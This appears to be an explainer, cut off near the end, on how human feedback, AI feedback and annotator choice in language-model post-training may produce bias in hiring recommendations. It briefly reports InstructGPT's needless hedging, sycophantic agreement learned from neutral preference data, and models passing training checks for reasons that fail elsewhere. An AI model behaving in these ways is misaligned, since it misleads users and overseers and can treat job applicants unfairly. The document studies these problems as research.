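# Human feedback in language model training and bias in hiring

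## How does human feedback shape what a model says about job applicants?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI established this approach with InstructGPT in 2022, and it became widely known when ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. Developers have since added other kinds of training, and they call the whole process post-training.

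Employers now use language models to sort job applications. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites UK survey figures in which 62% of companies use AI for hiring. Researchers who test the models find that a name or another sign of group membership can change which of several equally qualified applicants a model chooses. Annotators, the people who compare answers during training, may contribute to this bias because they have their own preferences and follow instructions that somebody wrote. But evidence that annotators' preferences differ and that hiring outputs are biased does not show that those differences cause the bias.

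In a hypothetical case, a recruiter at a logistics firm is hiring a payroll administrator. The recruiter pastes two résumés into a chatbot and types, "Which of these two applicants should we interview?" Danielle Reed has six years of payroll experience and no degree, while Sam Novak has three years and an accounting degree. The chatbot recommends Reed and adds a paragraph of reasons.

### From raw text to an assistant

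The chatbot began as a base model, which learns from a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model also learns the writers' attitudes to women, payroll clerks and accounting degrees from that text. At this stage, nobody marks one continuation as better than another.

A base model is a poor assistant for a recruiter because it continues the text it is given and may not answer the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Given the recruiter's question, it might well write a third résumé instead of an answer.

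Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to answer questions. The model still predicts the next token, but it now trains on example conversations with proper answers and learns to imitate them. The amount of human judgement involved depends on the recipe. Lambert says the InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, who had to decide what a good answer looks like. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, used about a million examples. Other language models wrote most of them, and people mainly chose the prompts, the models to imitate and the filters.

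### Turning comparisons into a score

Human judgement enters most directly at the next stage, when annotators compare answers. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because most people find them easier than writing a good answer. Some interfaces offer a scale, for instance eight points from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other, though developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists the decisions that designers make at this stage: whom to recruit, what to ask them, how to check their work, and how to combine several people's verdicts on the same answer.

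An annotator picks the better of two answers, but the better answer may still be a poor one, and the annotator's reasons usually go unrecorded. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check. The annotator preferred the longer answer, but the data don't show whether this was because of the name, the caution or the length.

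A reward model then learns from thousands of these choices. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it gives a single number for any prompt and answer. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,A)}}{e^{\,r(x,A)} + e^{\,r(x,B)}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, and *A* and *B* are the two answers. The curved sign means "beats", so the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator who sees *x* will prefer *A* to *B*. The terms *r(x,A)* and *r(x,B)* are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a score always gives a positive number, so the fraction falls between 0 and 1.

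The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% for a lead of one point, and 88% for a lead of two. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. This method assumes that a single scale of quality lies behind everyone's choices, so when annotators disagree, the two scores end up closer together.

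In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts in this step. No person judges the answers, even in cases unlike any the annotators saw. Liu and colleagues warn that training can push a model towards answers that were rare or absent in the comparisons, where the scores are least reliable. A recommendation to interview Danielle Reed may be one of those answers.

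### Variants with fewer people in them

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning step, with its penalty, has a known mathematical solution: the ideal model is the starting model with the probability of each answer scaled up or down according to its score. Read backwards, this means that one can recover the score from how far the probability has moved. For two answers to the same prompt, the difference in score is

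$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_0(A \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_0(B \mid x)}\right]$$

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers put this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model on the comparisons directly. Human judgement enters as it does in RLHF, through the comparisons, provided that people made them.

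Often a language model, rather than a person, compares the responses used in training. This is called AI feedback, and the model's prompt usually includes written principles for judging the responses. Anthropic introduced the approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI. People write the principles, and human preferences helped train the judging model, but nobody looks at each pair of responses. Companies are drawn to AI feedback because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI data are consistent but have more of it. Nobody outside the companies knows what mix of human and AI feedback the leading commercial models use.

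Some preference data need no judge. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' account of a fully open model family, describes pairs in which a large model wrote the "chosen" answer and a very small one wrote the "rejected" answer, assuming that the large model does better. A GPT model judged other pairs. Because the Allen Institute for AI releases the data and the intermediate versions of Olmo 3, researchers use it to try to find where in training a bias appears. If the model's hiring decisions shift during preference training, pairs like these are no evidence that annotators caused the shift, since no annotator chose between the answers.

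Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces preferences with a program that checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs, and the result is the reward. Tülu 3 used it on about 10,000 prompts, and DeepSeek's R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, relied on it far more heavily. No program can check whether Reed or Novak deserves the interview, so RLVR can affect what a model says about applicants only as a side effect of training on something else.

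### What employers ask for, and where a bias could start

A model may compare two applicants, score a single résumé, cut two hundred applications down to a shortlist, summarise an application for a manager, or write the job advertisement. Research concentrates on scores and comparisons because their results can be counted. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, gave each model the requirements of a role and two résumés in random order, and told it to output "1" or "2". Bone and colleagues also asked for a choice between two people and, as a check, for a rating of one applicant from 1 to 10. Summaries and advertisements are harder to audit. If a summary leaves out two of Reed's six years of experience, she may not get the interview, but a manager makes that decision. An advertisement can put people off applying, which leaves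 no rejected application to examine.

If the chatbot does treat Reed differently because she is a woman, the cause could lie in the pretraining text, which may connect payroll work with women more often than with men. It could also lie in the example answers or judgements used in post-training. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data include 110,295 conversations on safety, out of about 2.15 million, and Wang and colleagues found that 5.8% of these mention gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. Such material might teach a model how to treat a group even if no annotator compares any answers. Or the cause could be the employer's prompt. A recruiter might add "we want someone who will fit in with a young, energetic team", or a software vendor might include instructions, hidden from the recruiter, that tell the model to mark down gaps in employment. Two firms can therefore get different results from the same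 model without any retraining.

To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers put the same hiring question to a base model and its finished version. To see which part of post-training matters, they also need to test the versions in between. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested four versions of Olmo 3 (base, SFT, DPO and RLVR), though they asked for short stories about workers rather than hiring decisions. Comparisons with a base model are always somewhat imperfect because base models do not follow instructions. Gadhia and colleagues had to give theirs the opening of a story to complete, while the later versions got a direct request, so the prompt differed as well as the training.

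### The paired-résumé audit

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out matched fictional applications, and the same test works on a model. The auditor changes only the name on a résumé, from Danielle Reed to Daniel Reed, and asks the model again whether to interview Reed or another applicant, Novak. Because a model's output varies from run to run and may depend on which résumé comes first, Bone and colleagues asked each question twenty times, ten in each order. They covered 76 occupations, with ten pairs of applicants for each occupation and eight combinations of race, gender and age for each pair, which came to 121,600 answers per model.

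If a model advances Danielle in 14 of 20 runs and Daniel in 11, their rates are 70% and 55%. The callback gap, the difference in the share of applicants advanced, is 15 percentage points. One pair of names can't establish a general pattern, since a first name can also suggest age or class, so the average gap over many names and jobs is the measure that matters.

Auditors signal group membership in different ways. Bone and colleagues used names to signal race and gender, and graduation year to signal age. Wang and colleagues stated gender, race and disability in a block of text near the top of the résumé. Stating these attributes makes clear what information the model received, but it also makes the résumé look less like an ordinary application and may draw attention to the attribute being tested.

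A test of this kind detects whether a model treats people with the same record differently when their names differ, but it can miss unequal outcomes between groups. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and the model advances 30 of the women and 45 of the men. The callback gap is again 15 points, and the impact ratio, the women's selection rate divided by the men's, is 0.67. The model might have ignored names and marked down career breaks, which more of the women had. Swapping Danielle for Daniel would then change nothing, and the audit would find no difference. Conversely, a model that favours Danielle for payroll and Daniel for the warehouse may advance equal shares of women and men overall while treating both Reeds unfairly. The law has separate tests for unequal treatment and unequal outcomes.

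Treating applicants identically can also be the wrong standard. Wang and colleagues point out that US disability law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, which can mean deliberately treating a disabled applicant differently.

### Feedback about other things

Annotators seldom rate hiring decisions directly. The public examples are mostly everyday questions. In one task from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), an eye-tracking study, participants decided which of two answers gave more helpful advice on flavouring beef patties. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that longer answers had an advantage in all three sets of human judgements it examined. Politeness helped in two of them and made almost no difference in the third. Outsiders don't know how often hiring comes up in the companies' private data. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with all of its human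 preference data and the methods behind them.

If annotators do affect what happens to Danielle Reed, the effect has to carry over from their judgements about other things. That is possible in principle, because training changes the same network that will later process her résumé. Rewarding warm, encouraging replies might make a model generous to some applicants, and marking down stereotypes might make it overcorrect when an applicant has a woman's name, though both effects are guesses.

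There is some evidence that a model can pick up a preference from feedback that doesn't address it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model acquired a habit of agreeing with the user from comparisons that were neutral about agreement. The experimenters selected 25,000 of about 125,000 comparisons for this purpose, so the result shows that such transfer is possible, not that ordinary feedback causes it. Lambert finds that RLHF generalises across subjects far better than supervised fine-tuning does, but also that Tülu 3 kept its broad range of abilities after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Training on one subject can therefore leave a model's behaviour on others largely intact, and experiments are needed to find out whether it changes what a model says about job applicants.

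## Who gives the feedback, and who writes the instructions?

If judgements about beef patties and polite phrasing can carry over to Danielle Reed's résumé, it matters who made those judgements and what they were told to reward. OpenAI described both in some detail for InstructGPT. Outsiders know much less about the people whose feedback trains current models.

### The forty people behind InstructGPT

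*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. To screen candidates, the researchers asked them to flag text that could provoke strong negative feelings and to rank several answers to the same prompt, then checked how often the flags and rankings matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this last question because it couldn't legally hire by demographic group but wanted a team that would notice offence to many kinds of people. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but they applied these thresholds loosely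 and made the final choice by judgement.

Nineteen of the annotators answered a voluntary demographic survey. Fourteen were under 35 and none was 65 or older. There were about as many men as women, and 17 of the 19 had a degree. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Two people identified as Black. More than half the team didn't reply, so the full group may have looked different. The published results don't cover disability or work history, so we can't tell whether any of the respondents had ever hired anyone.

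Two annotators who judged the same answers agreed about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If there were no ties and every comparison split annotators in the same proportion, that rate would put about five in six annotators in the majority. A second group, which OpenAI hired without screening and whose judgments it did not use for training, agreed slightly more often, at 77%. Selecting people who thought like the researchers therefore doesn't seem to have produced an especially uniform team. To save money, OpenAI had only one annotator label most comparisons, so a minority opinion was usually the only one in the data for that prompt.

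Ouyang and colleagues write that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers" as well as to the annotators', because they wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and the waiting list for access had started with OpenAI employees. Some of the customers' requests probably concerned jobs, since the examples OpenAI modelled on real use include turning a résumé into a profile and writing an article about cover letters, though these are tasks for applicants rather than for employers choosing between them.

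Some evidence suggests that the model did not merely pick up the quirks of forty people. The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the base model it came from, about as often as the training annotators did. But people with very different values can share that preference, because GPT-3 often failed to answer the question at all. The unscreened group also came from the same two suppliers as the training annotators.

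### What outsiders know about today's annotators

The teams have grown since then, and much of what the public knows about them comes from leaks, layoffs and trade unions. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed at least 500 of the 1,500 people on its annotation team, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The company kept hiring annotators who specialize in fields such as medicine and finance.

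Other developers reach annotators through intermediaries. Futurism describes how Surge AI, a labelling company worth billions, recruits contractors through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, to train models such as Anthropic's Claude. It describes a wider industry of remote contract workers, often in the Philippines, Pakistan, Kenya or India, most of them overworked and badly paid. Some annotators work in richer countries. A report on North American data workers by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, quotes a man who rates search results for Google products but is employed by Telus, a supplier. The report also describes workers' fear of breaking non-disclosure agreements, which helps explain why so little information comes from annotators themselves.

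Specialists are clearly better at judging answers that can be wrong. A doctor can spot a dangerous dose that a generalist may miss. It is harder to say who is an expert on whether Reed or Novak should get an interview. A payroll manager would know more about the job than most people, but not necessarily more about fairness.

A headcount or a list of countries leaves out the annotators' age, sex and education, which made up most of what OpenAI's survey covered in 2022. It also leaves out how often annotators agree with each other and how many failed a test of agreement with the company. Because companies don't disclose their mix of human and AI feedback, outsiders can't work out what share of a model's preference data came from Kenya, from doctors, or from people who have read many job applications.

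### How instructions decide a comparison

Annotators' ratings reflect the instructions they are given as well as their own tastes. OpenAI told its annotators to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and defined each word. "Harmless" included not denigrating members of certain groups and not using biased language against them. Annotators also ticked a box if an answer denigrated a "protected class". This definition of harmless plainly covers an insult to women, but it is less clear whether it covers a polite paragraph recommending the male candidate for a job.

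The attention to offensive speech had mixed results. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. But Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, which test whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to their counterparts.

Instructions also rank the criteria, because an answer can be both helpful and harmful. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In that evaluation, annotators could still prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a "high stakes domain". The examples given were loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice, followed by "etc.", so an annotator looking at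 a recruiter's question would have had to decide whether hiring counted.

Worked examples clarify some of what the definitions leave open. OpenAI's annotators learned that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer corrects the premise, and "It's not totally clear" is a bad answer. Coyne notes that researchers on an earlier OpenAI project judged about 100 comparisons themselves before giving them to annotators.

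Instructions to annotators can have effects their writers did not want. InstructGPT, for example, tended to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that the outcome depended on too many factors to predict. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. They did not test this by training a second model under different instructions, and they say that the effect of instructions on a model's behaviour needs more study.

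Developers can also remove annotators who disagree with them. Suppose seven out of ten annotators prefer direct answers and three prefer cautious ones. Of the 45 pairs of annotators, 24 agree, which is 53%. If the developer dismisses the three, agreement rises to 100%, although nobody has changed their mind. A high agreement rate may therefore mean that the question was easy, that the instructions were clear, or that annotators who disagreed were removed. In a 2022 project that Coyne describes, Anthropic's researchers did not filter annotators by agreement. They banned a few for very poor work and let the rest interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

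The same conscientious annotator could prefer either of two hiring answers, depending on which version of the guidelines is in force. For example, the recruiter might mention that the payroll team consists of five men. One answer recommends Danielle Reed for her longer experience in payroll. A second answer is identical except for one more sentence: "She would also bring some balance to an all-male team." The annotator would choose the second answer if the guidelines favor answers that take account of under-represented groups, and the first if they favor answers that judge applicants on qualifications alone.

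### Disputed rules about discrimination

Companies do revise their guidelines on subjects like this. In September 2025, Politico reported on two versions of the guidelines for annotators working on Apple's AI models. According to MobileSyrup (2025), the guidelines came from a subcontractor in Barcelona, and the newer version appeared shortly after Donald Trump returned to office. According to 9to5Mac, the newer version no longer had sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It added diversity, equity and inclusion policies to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. Apple and the subcontractor, Transperfect, denied the report.

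AppleInsider disputed Politico's interpretation. It said that a note that discrimination is harmful had replaced the removed text, and that Apple had changed its guidelines but not its policy. The two outlets agree that the wording changed. That does not show that annotators began to choose different answers, and it is even weaker evidence that Apple's models now treat anyone differently.

The evidence about xAI concerns what its instructions said, not a change to them. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, a reprint of a Business Insider investigation from February 2025, describes training documents for Grok, xAI's chatbot. The company told annotators to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Its sample prompts included the question of whether it is possible to be racist against white people. An annotator given those instructions would probably mark down the sentence about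 an all-male team, whatever their own view of it.

### What an annotator's verdict is for

Whether any of this is objectionable depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which developers rarely specify and often mix.

Annotators may be there to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. Designers would then naturally ask them, "Which best fits company policy?", and would have no reason to defer to an annotator they thought was wrong. On this account, a demographically skewed pool is not a fault in itself, and Coyne would even expect the pool to lean towards people who resemble the designers. Annotators need only predict what the designers would say, so a 25-year-old in Manila who does that reliably is an ideal recruit.

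Designers may instead use annotators as a source of evidence, because annotators know something the designers don't. If the designers want to know what a community thinks, the pool has to resemble the community, as in an opinion poll, and dissent is part of the result. The 19 people in OpenAI's survey, none of them over 64 and few of them American, would be a poor sample for finding out what US job applicants consider fair. If the designers want to know whether an answer is harmful, variety in the pool matters more than proportions. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in certain social positions can often see harms that outsiders miss. An annotator who has been seriously ill might notice that marking applicants down for a career gap penalises illness. One or two such annotators could be enough to reveal the problem, provided that the designers don't lose their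 objection by averaging the ratings.

The third possibility is that annotators have authority. Their decision then counts even if the designers think it mistaken, because the annotators are a random and representative group that acts as a "mini-legislature". A skewed pool is most damaging here, since the group's right to decide comes from being representative. Dismissing members for disagreeing with the company would defeat the purpose. The company must also agree to be bound, and Coyne admits that it rarely does so explicitly. One objection is that annotators answer to the designers and so cannot have authority over them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then submit to their supervision. That shows such an arrangement is possible, but a freelancer who may lose the work by disagreeing is much less independent than an agency.

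Coyne classes InstructGPT as an extension of its designers' judgement, given the tests of agreement and the researchers' statement. But in one test, the researchers asked candidates which groups they could judge offensive speech about. That doesn't fit Coyne's classification, because it treats candidates as knowing something the researchers don't. It makes little sense to recruit people for that knowledge and then reject them for disagreeing.

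Coyne also argues that an instruction to pick "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers leaves annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own view, and that this may partly explain why agreement is often low. OpenAI surveyed its annotators, and all 19 who responded agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. This is some evidence against Coyne's explanation, but people can each be sure of the task and still understand it differently.

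Coyne recommends splitting the task and giving annotators a different role for each part. In the case of Reed and Novak, people who run payroll departments can give evidence on the factual question of whether six years of experience predicts better payroll work than an accounting degree. Reasonable people continue to disagree about whether the make-up of the team should count. Coyne would leave that decision either to the designers, who then answer for it, or to a representative body. Asking annotators for a single choice between two answers mixes both questions together. It also makes it easier for a company to present its own policy as the public's verdict, and so to appear less responsible for the consequences than it is.

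### From annotators to written principles

The wording of the principles matters more with AI feedback, because a model, rather than a human annotator, applies them to each comparison. In a team of forty annotators with equal workloads, one person's taste affects 2.5% of the preference data, but a sentence in the judging model's prompt can affect every comparison it is relevant to.

The people who write the principles don't fully control how they are applied, however. Coyne points out that the judging model has to interpret the words, and that it does so from its pretraining text. They may write "do not discriminate", but what the model learned from millions of web pages helps determine whether "we want someone energetic" counts as discrimination against older applicants. The judge could therefore reintroduce associations from pretraining, even if the principle was meant to keep them out.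 Some researchers have had members of the public choose the principles, but the model still interprets them.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the purpose is to help models use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

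According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users give instructions subject to both. In hiring, the developer may be a software vendor and the user is the recruiter. Reed gives no instructions, but the value of care covers her because it includes attention to the circumstances of people whom the model's work affects. If the recruiter wants somebody "young", faithfulness to the recruiter and care for Reed may call for different answers.

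Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that the five values frequently conflict. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. Examples matter here for the same reason they did with InstructGPT's annotators. An earlier version of the Spec had a rule called "Uphold fairness", but that title is too short to settle whether fairness allows the sentence about the all-male team, so the text and examples have to.

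OpenAI staff write the Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and dozens of people have contributed text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Colleagues from research, product, safety, policy, legal and communications also give input, and OpenAI has made many changes in response to public comments. The number of writers may be close to that of the forty annotators of 2022, but all of the writers work for the company whose models they are writing about. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI is practising extension openly by writing so much down. OpenAI defends this by arguing that intelligence alone cannot settle ethical trade-offs, and that a model told only to be "helpful and safe" would make those choices itself, leaving people with nothing definite to argue with.

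Governments can also put pressure on the people who write the instructions. In December 2025 the White House issued guidance for federal agencies on avoiding "woke" AI, following an executive order that July. David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, had described the order as aimed mainly at diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). A developer that sells to the government therefore has a commercial reason to review what its rules require on those subjects, whether people or models apply them.

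The Spec states what OpenAI intends, but OpenAI does not present it as a full account of its training, so readers can't tell from it which rules reached annotators, which reached a judging model, and which reached neither. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company acknowledged again in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. OpenAI says this is partly because training lags behind revisions, training sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. For instance, a model might learn to avoid biased language in conversation and still rank Daniel above Danielle when a recruiter asks only for a "1" or a "2".

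## Do different annotators produce different models?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the judgements of one team of forty people, so nobody knows how a different team would have changed the model. To test whether the choice of annotators matters, researchers have to train copies of the same model on feedback from different groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany.

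### The same answers, rated by different people

Participants from the research platform Prolific rated answers to questions about gender. Ali and colleagues took the questions from existing test collections, and some were openly hostile, such as "Why are Australian women so aggressive and stupid?" A small model with no safety filtering wrote the answers. For some answers, it was told to respond as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person, so the 1,761 answers expressed a wide range of attitudes.

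Each participant rated five answers from the pool, using a five-point scale to show how far they agreed that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotypically biased and helpful. This produced 25 ratings per person and 27,375 in all, with about three people rating each answer. The sample was young and leaned liberal, with 44% aged 30 or under, 4% over 60, and 19% describing themselves as conservative or rather conservative. It included 138 Black participants.

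Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, not in average ratings. Odds are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. If 40% of women agree that an answer is toxic, their odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The men's odds would be 18% lower, at 0.55, which corresponds to about 35% of men. The statistical model holds age, politics, ethnicity and country constant, so the comparison is between men and women who are alike in those respects.

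Men also had 21% lower odds of giving a higher rating for stereotypical bias. Black participants had 58% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for sensitivity, and 44% higher odds for emotional awareness. People in their fifties had 41% lower odds than the youngest group of giving a higher rating for helpfulness. For conservatives compared with liberals, the paper's abstract gives 27.9% for emotional awareness. In the results table, 27.9% is the figure for sensitivity and the figure for emotional awareness is 27.1%, so the error makes no practical difference.

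Neither politics nor ethnicity predicted ratings of toxicity or stereotypical bias, and Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Of the 70 comparisons in the tables, seven passed the usual 5% test of significance, but three or four would pass by chance alone. The two involving conservatives have the weakest statistical support, so they are the most likely to be due to chance.

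### From ratings to models

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies of a model with DPO, using one group's ratings for each copy. They compared women's and men's ratings of toxicity, and ratings of emotional awareness from liberals and conservatives and from White and Black participants. The two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. The researchers repeated this on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the fine-tuned models' answers.

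Ali and colleagues found that the copies did differ. Toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings than on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. The paper's introduction gives the three differences as 3.4, 5.0 and 4.7 percentage points. The differences are small, but all three are statistically significant and the pattern held across the seven models. They also took little data to produce. The 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings of emotional awareness in total, so each side of that comparison can have used at most 690.

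Black participants and conservatives were more likely than others to call an answer emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. One possible explanation is that people who rate most answers highly give a model less information about which answers are better. Another is that GPT-4o-mini scored the models for emotional awareness, and the participants did not rate the finished models. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but Ali and colleagues acknowledge that an automated scorer may miss cultural nuance. If Black participants value something in an answer that GPT-4o-mini does not detect, a model could suit them better and still get a lower score. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the groups' feedback produced different models, but much weaker evidence that any of those models was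 better.

All seven models chosen were "uncensored", without the safety behaviour of a commercial chatbot, and two scored no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A few hundred ratings may change models like these more than they would change one that has already had extensive post-training.

### The effect of scales and votes

Ali and colleagues also trained models on all annotators' pooled toxicity ratings, varying only how they recorded or combined the ratings. The table shows how much each model's toxicity changed from before training.

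| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Five-point scale, average for each answer | −0.229 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, every rating kept | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, majority rating | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

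The treatment of disagreement affected toxicity more than the sex of the raters did. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than taking the majority rating, while the gap between women's and men's feedback was 0.035. The effect of the rating scale fell between the two, with five points reducing toxicity by 0.044 more than two. The political and ethnic differences are in emotional awareness, which has a different score, so they can't be compared directly with these figures.

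Majority voting may have done badly because there was often no majority. Three people using a five-point scale can easily give three different ratings, and the researchers broke ties at random. That would explain why the majority rating was barely better than one person's. Averaging also leaves one rating per answer, but it did nearly as well as keeping all the ratings, so having fewer ratings was not the only reason majority voting did badly. The result for unanimous ratings is harder to interpret because participants disagreed in about 85% of cases, so requiring unanimity removed most of the training data.

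The comparison of scales is also limited because Ali and colleagues made the shorter scales by merging or dropping points from the five-point ratings. People offered only "agree" and "disagree" might have answered differently.

The training method also mattered. On combined ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another, reduced it by 0.020. A company could therefore recruit a balanced team of annotators and still lose much of their input because of technical decisions that look neutral.

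### Whose idea of equal treatment?

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) studied a question closer to hiring than toxicity or emotional awareness. They asked people whether two texts that differ mainly in the group they mention should be treated the same. A paired-résumé audit assumes that they should.

The texts were pairs of online comments, many of them toxic, and annotators judged whether a moderator could fairly delete one comment and leave the other. For example, one comment might insult Catholics while the other made the same remark about women. Lerner and colleagues picked 1,500 pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed most. They recruited 1,000 people, gave each 20 pairs, and asked for their own opinion and a guess at what the average American would say.

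People's own opinions varied with education and politics. Those whose education ended at high school had 21% lower odds than graduates of accepting unequal treatment. Political independents had 19% lower odds than Democrats, while Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly. People aged 38 or over had 15% lower odds than younger people according to the results table, although the paper's text reports the opposite. Men and women gave almost identical answers. The abstract also lists race and LGBTQ+ identity, but these significantly predicted only what people thought the average American would say.

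Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers, programs that predict how an annotator will answer, on one group's labels at a time. These classifiers do much the same job as reward models. The classifier trained on a group's own labels did not always predict that group's answers best, as it should have if it had simply absorbed the group's outlook. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the classifier trained on men's labels scored 62.7% at predicting women's answers, while the one trained on women's labels scored 62.0%. At predicting non-White annotators' answers, the classifier trained on White annotators' labels scored 58.4%, while the one trained on non-White annotators' labels scored 55.6%.

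Classifiers trained on groups that differed in gender, race or age differed from one another by more than chance, but none could be called "the women's view" of fairness. Lerner and colleagues suspect that the amount of data from each group and the level of disagreement within it played a part. The classifiers also learned from guesses about the average American, because most of the older data that the researchers added for training did not include personal opinions. A classifier trained on younger people's labels therefore learned partly what younger people believe about the public, which may not be what they think is fair.

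### How much does the group explain?

If sex or politics were the main reason why people rate answers differently, members of the same group should largely agree with one another. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *Dₒ* is the observed disagreement between people who rated the same answer, and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the ratings randomly across the answers. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If the observed disagreement is 1.0 and the expected disagreement is 1.6, alpha is 1 − 1.0/1.6, or about 0.38.

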